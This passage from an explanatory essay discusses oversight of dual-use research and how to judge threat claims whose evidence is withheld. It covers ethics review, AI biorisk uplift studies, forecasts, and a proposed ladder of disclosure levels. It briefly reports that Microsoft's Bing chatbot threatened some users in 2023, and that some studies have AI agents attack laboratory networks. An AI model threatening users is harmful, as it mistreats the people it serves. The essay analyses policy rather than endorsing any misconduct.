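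Some scientists restrain themselves without a rule requiring it. In a 2009 survey by the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, about 15 per cent of the life scientists who responded said they had changed what they did because of dual-use concerns. Some had avoided a project or a collaboration, and others had limited what they communicated. Most of those invited didn't respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject, so the true share could well be lower. The survey figure also doesn't show whether the experiments they gave up were dangerous or useful.

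Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review required applicants to a grant programme for AI research to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. They received no money until they had completed the process with a faculty panel. Bernstein and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Society Review* that 58 per cent of the researchers they surveyed thought the process had influenced their project's design, and that all were willing to go through it again.

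The survey was small, and the 95 per cent range for that 58 per cent runs from 37 to 77 per cent. It also measured researchers' opinions of the process, not how much harm the changes prevented. Still, the review happens while a researcher can easily change the plan, whereas conference reviewers see only the finished paper.

### Who reviews, and whose work escapes

Even early review depends on reviewers who understand the threat. The 2017 framework called for experts in security, biodefence, law and ethics as well as science. The health department didn't publish the reviewers' qualifications, so GAO couldn't determine whether the group had the necessary expertise. Officials said they kept the membership confidential partly because people had threatened staff over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. That is a good reason to withhold names, but the department could still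 have described the group's expertise.

University ethics boards often have no reason to consider misuse, because their main task is to protect study participants. A study in which an AI agent attacks only an isolated laboratory network has no participants, so it usually gets no review. Happe and Cito identified nine papers in which a board might have had something to examine, in some cases because the agent could reach the public internet. None of the nine mentioned a review. After the accidents of 2026, internet access alone seems enough reason to ask for one.

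Private research can escape review altogether. The 2017 framework covered only research proposed for health department funding. White House officials couldn't tell GAO how much work on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded. In 2009, GAO had recommended that a single body periodically assess high-security laboratories across the country, but the White House disagreed. Without such a body, the government may not know about a private laboratory that hasn't registered to work with a listed agent.

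### What review costs

The two bird flu projects that reviewers approved in 2018 had passed scientific review in 2013. The government stopped their risky experiments in October 2014 and released the money for them in 2019. The general funding pause accounted for just over three years of that delay, and the new review and the funding decision took up to two more. The researchers could spend their grants on safer work in the meantime, but the delay postponed any results from the stopped experiments.

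How much the delay mattered depends on the value of the experiments. Seven of the eight experts who spoke to GAO said that such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven said it had done so only incrementally. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO chose them partly for their range of views, so the even split is weak evidence of what scientists generally think. If the doubters are right, the delay mostly held back knowledge, but if the others are right, it may also have held back some protection against a pandemic.

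Oversight can also get in the way during an emergency. The CDC could have controlled risky experiments on SARS-CoV-2 by adding the virus to the select agent list. But laboratories would then have had to report every patient sample that contained it, and only registered laboratories with vetted staff could have worked on treatments. The law let the CDC exempt laboratories for no more than 60 days, so the CDC left the virus off the list. This was understandable, but it left some dangerous experiments without that oversight. A longer exemption for diagnosis and treatment would have made the choice much easier.

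Reviewers can make oversight less burdensome by spending less time on routine work. Under the biosafety policy that NIH proposed in August 2026, a single committee member could approve some lower-risk experiments, such as work with well-characterised cell lines. The current guidelines don't allow this. The change would give committees more time for dangerous projects, as long as nobody misclassified a dangerous project as routine.

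## How to judge claims whose evidence is withheld

A review committee can ask to see the details of an experiment before approving it, but members of the public who hear that something could cause mass harm usually can't. Scientists normally trust a result because other people can inspect the method, repeat the work and report mistakes. But a full account of how to cause a catastrophe might help someone cause it, so people may have to decide whether to believe a warning, and whether to pay for precautions, without seeing the evidence. Secrecy can also delay the correction of a mistake, as it did with botulinum toxin H.

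### Three grounds for believing a threat claim

People who warn of a new danger may have demonstrated part of it, inferred it from known parts, or relied on expert judgement.

Demonstration is the strongest of these. The horsepox synthesis showed that a laboratory could assemble a virus of that family from synthetic DNA. But nobody demonstrates a whole catastrophe, so what the researchers did always falls short of the event they fear. If they also withhold the details, outsiders have only their word that the demonstration happened as described.

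GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is an example of inference from parts. It considers how future AI systems might lower the barriers to an attack by identifying viruses that could cause epidemics, teaching laboratory skills, and helping to plan the operation. Outsiders can check much of an argument like this because most of its parts are usually public, and the claimant needs to withhold only the sensitive ones.

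An attacker who is likely to succeed at each step of an attack may still be likely to fail overall. If an attack needs five steps and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance at each, the whole attack succeeds about a third of the time. With a 50 per cent chance at each step, it succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try, and either assumption may be wrong. Tools can also be harder to use than their descriptions suggest. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience describes getting lost in a database of AI-predicted protein structures, even though a chatbot could explain the terms.

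Expert judgement is the weakest of the three grounds for a claim when the event has never happened. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but nobody has had that kind of feedback about engineered pandemics. Experts may still have useful knowledge about which steps are difficult. However, expert judgement is the only one of the three that claimants can still offer when they can reveal nothing else, and in that case the public learns only that some knowledgeable people are worried.

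### The sceptics' case

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, ran into this problem when he examined claims that a biological catastrophe could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Many of these claims came from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. He says some of them told him they couldn't explain the threat because the details were an information hazard, and turned down his suggestion that a government health agency or the CIA evaluate their concerns.

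Thorstad therefore examined the published arguments. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he discusses Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Thorstad finds that sceptics already accept Ord's supporting facts, such as laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of cheap biotechnology, and that these facts come nowhere near establishing such a high figure. He notes that the largest death toll in the US government's thousand-page study of gain-of-function research was 80 million. He thinks a claim as extraordinary as Ord's requires extraordinary evidence, which Ord hasn't supplied.

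Thorstad is right to complain about secrecy, because someone with overwhelming evidence and someone with a vague worry can both say that the details are too dangerous to share. Hearing this should therefore hardly change anyone's mind. A confidential evaluation would help tell the two apart, because the person with good evidence has less to fear from it. Some may have honest reasons to refuse one, for example that a security agency might want the weapon for itself. But outsiders have little reason to act on evidence that none of them may see.

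His conclusion about the size of the risk is narrower than it may look. An epidemic that killed ten million people wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, but preventing it would justify extensive regulation. Some of the experts he cites were also writing about the amateur biology of their own time. One reader replied that even if amateur biology in 2085 were certain to be very dangerous, nobody could have empirical evidence for that yet.

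Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, raised similar doubts about AI. They found four studies of whether language models helped people plan a biological attack:

| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet alone? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student exercise, 2023 | 9 to 12 | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
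| OpenAI | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

They concluded that the evidence didn't support the popular concern, and that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. They added that dismissing the risk from future systems would be irresponsible. Their conclusion about language models is now out of date. In later trials, language models greatly improved novices' scores on computer-based tasks, though the Cambridge laboratory trial found no significant effect on its core tasks.

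Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the methods has held up better, and it applies to reassuring results too. They count Anthropic's study, which reported "minor uplift", among those that found no significant increase, but nobody can judge that result without knowing how many people took part. The three studies with an internet comparison all involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so a shared mistake could have affected all three.

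### The danger of waiting for proof

If people refuse to act until they have full public proof, they may get that proof only when the harm occurs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because it favours attention to risks that are easy to measure and have happened before, and depends on what companies choose to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on its cause.

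Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. Ignorance about a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced systems, independent risk assessments and incident reports. One measure would deal directly with secret evidence by giving the public a redacted version of a developer's documents and the authorities the full text.

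Stephen Casper also co-wrote the sceptical review with Peppin. The two positions are compatible because, if the evidence is thin, governments can require better evidence without assuming that it will show a large danger.

Casper and colleagues compare demands for more proof about AI with the tactics of tobacco companies, which used such demands to delay regulation. The comparison doesn't work well for secret threats, because the tobacco companies disputed research that anyone could read, whereas Thorstad was asking to be shown an argument in the first place. Casper and colleagues' case for process rules is also stronger for some rules than others. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork, but an independent risk assessment costs more and requires assessors who understand the threat.

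Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society unprotected. A partial solution is to require less evidence for measures that take few resources and are easy to reverse. A confidential briefing or a two-month pause can rest on much weaker evidence than a permanent ban.

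### What forecasters expected, and how they did

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology. Their median estimate was a 0.3 per cent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. They thought this would rise to 1.5 per cent if a language model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most didn't expect that to happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it in tests published with the survey.

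Forecasters predicted about five times as many successes with language models in the Cambridge trial as there were. They overestimated how much novices would accomplish with the models' knowledge, whereas the experts in the survey underestimated how soon the models would acquire it. These are only two results, but they are a reason to ask forecasters about each step separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a plausible overall forecast.

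Nobody can yet test the estimates of how likely the epidemic itself is. Even ten years without an epidemic would do little to show which estimate was right, because the chance of that outcome is 97 per cent under the lower estimate and 86 per cent under the higher.

Experts also disagree a good deal. Thorstad reports that leading effective altruists put the risk of a biological existential catastrophe by 2100 at between 1 and 3.3 per cent, while many estimates by the researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie are orders of magnitude lower. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* and came away reassured, reporting that biological weapons are hard to make and that AI may not change this much in the near term. People with that background are well placed to judge how hard the laboratory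 work is, but not necessarily how fast AI will improve.

### Checking without publishing

Experts don't agree on how to handle dangerous information. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* gives the views of 11 biosecurity experts, one of whom would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary. Anonymity let them speak candidly, but it also keeps readers from looking up their records or interests. There are several ways to check a claim without publishing all the evidence or asking readers to take it on trust.

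The easiest way to check a claim whose evidence is withheld is to let a few outside reviewers read all the evidence and publish a verdict. They can find gaps in the reasoning, but they may not notice if the data are wrong. They also can't check what they aren't allowed to see, as when OpenAI limited its outside investigators to seven days of the Hugging Face incident. Reviewers should therefore say publicly what they asked for and didn't get.

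Managed access lets more people work with the material for longer and try analyses the original team didn't think of. The DNA-screening study provided this access by giving its sensitive data to an outside body that vets applicants. But each additional person with access increases the chance of a leak.

Independent replication is the best check, because it can expose bad data as well as bad reasoning. But repeating a dangerous experiment recreates the hazard. A second team can often repeat only a harmless part. Reviewers can also set a test to which only they know the answers. For example, someone who claims to have a secret method for finding weaknesses in a screening system could try it on a mock system in which the reviewers have planted some.

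Researchers who withhold evidence can explain why. This doesn't verify their claim, but it lets others debate whether the secrecy is justified. Saying nothing also may not prevent discussion of the subject. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish warn on the Effective Altruism Forum that discussions may move to unregulated forums, where well-meaning people spread dangerous ideas out of ignorance.

### Navaie's rules for withholding evidence

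Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes detailed rules for combining these methods. They are meant for research on making AI systems safe, where the usual worry is that a developer will hide evidence of danger. With a threat claim the worry is that secrecy will hide a lack of evidence, but much of the procedure could be the same. It starts with a "disclosure ladder" of four levels:

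| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where legal, evaluation methods and results |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without dangerous details, plus a record of the reasons |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who try to repeat or break the result |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reasons for it now, and the material once the risk falls or defences exist |

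A threat claim at L3 deserves less confidence than one at L2 until the material is released, unless the researchers also give vetted outsiders access. Somebody outside the team can test an L2 result straight away, but it may be years before anyone can test an L3 result, even though everyone will eventually see the material. For judging a claim, the levels therefore aren't a simple scale from open to secret.

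Each restriction has to be approved by a committee that includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the field. If the claim will be used to justify releasing a system or making a government decision, Navaie requires a formal body with permanent members and recorded minutes. A warning that asks for new legislation would presumably need such a body too.

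The committee must answer five questions in writing:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
2. How plausible is this, and how much harm would it do?
3. Could redaction, aggregation or controlled access reduce the risk?
4. Which level of the ladder applies?
5. When, or under what conditions, will the committee reconsider?

If any answer is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. Its members sign an entry in a public log that gives the level, the kinds of material withheld and the date for reconsidering the restriction. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A challenge leads to a second review, in which at least half the members must be new.

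This procedure would have helped Thorstad by giving him named people to question and a way to appeal, even if he never saw the details. But the lead researcher helps decide whether to withhold her own evidence, and a company can sometimes use its internal safety team in place of the outside expert. Attackers may also learn where to look from the public log.

A more basic limitation is that the committee decides whether secrecy is justified, not whether the claim is true. It could answer all five questions carefully about a result that later turned out to be wrong. For threat claims, a sixth question would make sense: who has checked the result, and what did they find? Navaie requires an independent check for major safety claims, but as a separate rule.

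Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of such citations is 0 to 27.8 per cent. Nine of the ten did discuss the limits of their results or the remaining risk.

Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field. That is probably right, but the pilot is weaker evidence for it than the range suggests. If one paper in five had been independently verified, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 11 per cent of the time. Navaie also coded the papers alone, and the range doesn't allow for coding mistakes. The method also misses later checks, because a paper can hardly cite a replication done after it was published. A larger study,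 with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of his principles, and says that independent verification scored "near zero" in every group. But the averages in his table are 0.75 to 1 in three of the four groups. A score of 1 means that the authors checked their work thoroughly but nobody independent did, so the table still suggests that outside checks were rare, but not that the authors did no checking.

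### One claim, step by step

Suppose a university team announces that an AI tool lets ordinary biology graduates complete a step towards a biological weapon that used to require a specialist. The team won't publicly name the tool or the step but wants the government to make the developer withdraw the tool. An official who has seen similar claims fail gives this one a 10 per cent chance of being true, and the announcement alone shouldn't raise that estimate much.

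The team can safely publish the number of participants, the comparison group, the success rates and its sources of funding. If it tested only six people and had no comparison group that used only the internet, the official doesn't need to examine the claim further. If the design is sound, a committee's decision to approve controlled access and reconsider in a year makes the secrecy easier to accept but adds little to the evidence for the claim.

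Two outside readers then study the full results. Suppose readers like these endorse 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. If they endorse this one, the official should raise her estimate from 10 to about 31 per cent. If the team had chosen sympathetic readers who would endorse 60 per cent of false claims, the same endorsement would raise it only to about 13 per cent. Including a known sceptic is therefore worthwhile.

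Next, a second laboratory repeats the trial with new participants and a harmless proxy task. Suppose such a trial gives a positive result 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. A positive result would raise the estimate from 31 to about 88 per cent, and a negative one would lower it to about 9 per cent. These figures hold only if the two checks don't share a mistake. If the proxy task is much easier than the real step, it could mislead both the readers and the second laboratory.

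How long the official can wait for the second trial depends on how the tool is distributed. If it runs only on the developer's computers, the government could ask for a suspension at a 31 per cent probability that the claim is true, and lift it if the second trial fails. If anyone can download the tool, each week of delay means more copies that can't be recalled, so the case for acting before the result is stronger. But withdrawing the tool early would also take it away from scientists who use it for medicine, and the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

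The team might instead refuse every check, including a confidential reading by a government agency. The official could treat the announcement as a tip and have her own experts test the likely tools, but the announcement would be a poor basis for a law.
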